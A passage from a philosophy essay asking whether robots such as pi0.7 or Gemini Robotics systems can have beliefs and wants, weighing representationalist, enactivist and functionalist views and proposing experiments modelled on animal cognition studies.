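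The experimenters could then show the robot that the apparent apple was a picture glued to a screen, as Schleihauf and colleagues did with chimpanzees. They could also test whether it can tell when it is guessing. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which one model plans and another controls the movements of a whole humanoid robot. Its developers introduced a test of whether the planning model can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help when uncertain. A robot that asked for help when it had not seen the apple go in, but not when it had, would be behaving somewhat like the chimpanzees that took a smaller, certain reward when they had been guessing.

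If a robot passed all these tests, its behaviour would be hard to explain unless it had an internal record of where the apple was and used that record to decide what to do. For a representationalist like Dretske, this would be most of what belief requires. But the robot's movement would mainly have given the experimenters something to observe. By the argument about switching off an agent's tools, a robot whose motors lost power halfway to the box would keep whatever belief it had.

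The robot's wants are much more doubtful. The chimpanzee reaches for the apple because it wants to eat it, while the robot reaches because of its prompt. Even how hard π0.7 tries seems to depend on its instructions. The prompt includes a quality score from 1 to 5, which the developers always set to 5, and a statement that the robot is making no mistakes. Both direct the model to move as robots did in the best recordings. With a score of 1, it would presumably fetch the apple clumsily and still be following its prompt just as well, whereas a chimpanzee that fumbles the apple has failed to do what it wanted.

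### Only living things have a point of view

Some enactivists, including the biologist Francisco Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson, think that this difference goes back to being alive. They make a broader claim than the enactivists who say that perceiving is a skilled activity. Applied to belief, the argument goes like this:

1. A living thing constantly rebuilds the parts that keep it going, and dies if it stops.
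2. Some things are therefore good or bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. Sugar is only a molecule, but it is food for a bacterium because of how the bacterium lives.
3. Only something for which things can be good or bad has a point of view.
4. A belief belongs to a point of view, because being wrong has to be a failure for the believer.
5. A robot that doesn't maintain itself has no point of view, so it has no beliefs.

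This would explain why it is wrong to say that a missile had a false belief when it missed the aeroplane. It missed by the standards of the people who fired it, but nothing went badly for the missile. The argument differs from Searle's, since he allowed that an artificial machine with the brain's causal powers could think, and didn't say that it would have to keep itself alive.

Functionalists reply that if needs matter to belief, they matter because they set goals, make some outcomes worse than others, and lead the creature to correct its mistakes. Engineers could give a robot states that do the same. For example, it could have to find its own electricity, avoid damage, and give up other tasks when its battery was low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Tom Ziemke's similar suggestion that layers of bodily regulation in a robot might ground emotion and meaning.

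An enactivist can answer that a robot with a flat battery hasn't died, since someone can recharge it next year, and that its "needs" are only settings its designers chose. In the discussion where Harnad made his point about definition, another participant said similarly that a robot might defend itself against being dismantled because its designer made it do so, but that it can't really be afraid if it has no feelings.

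That is a good objection to saying that the robot is afraid or that its survival matters morally, but a weaker one to saying that it has beliefs. The step from having a point of view to being able to be wrong is the weakest part of the enactive argument, because there are other accounts of what makes a state wrong. On the view Coelho Mollo and Millière defend, a toad's visual state can be mistaken because evolution gave it a function, and training might give a robot's states functions too. Evolution acts on living things, but on this account being alive isn't what makes the mistake possible.

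Living things also have many beliefs that would probably never harm them if wrong, such as the belief that Balzac married in Paris. The enactivist can reply that a believer needs something at stake, even if many of her beliefs don't affect it. But suppose that surgeons gradually replaced a person's organs, and then her cells, with durable parts that did the same work and needed only electricity. If she went on talking, planning and looking for her keys in the drawer, it would be strange to say that she had stopped believing they were there. An enactivist might say that she kept her beliefs because she had once been alive, or that the example assumes functionalism by supposing that such parts could do the same work. The second reply is fair, and nobody can run the experiment.

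A robot with something like needs would at least be easier to study. Experimenters could let it learn that one lever opens a cupboard of charged batteries and another opens one of spare grippers. They could then remove the levers, either charge the robot fully or replace its worn gripper, and put the levers back. If its choice of lever changed accordingly, with no new instruction, they would have done to a robot what Adams and Dickinson did to rats, by changing what it needed without changing what it had learned.
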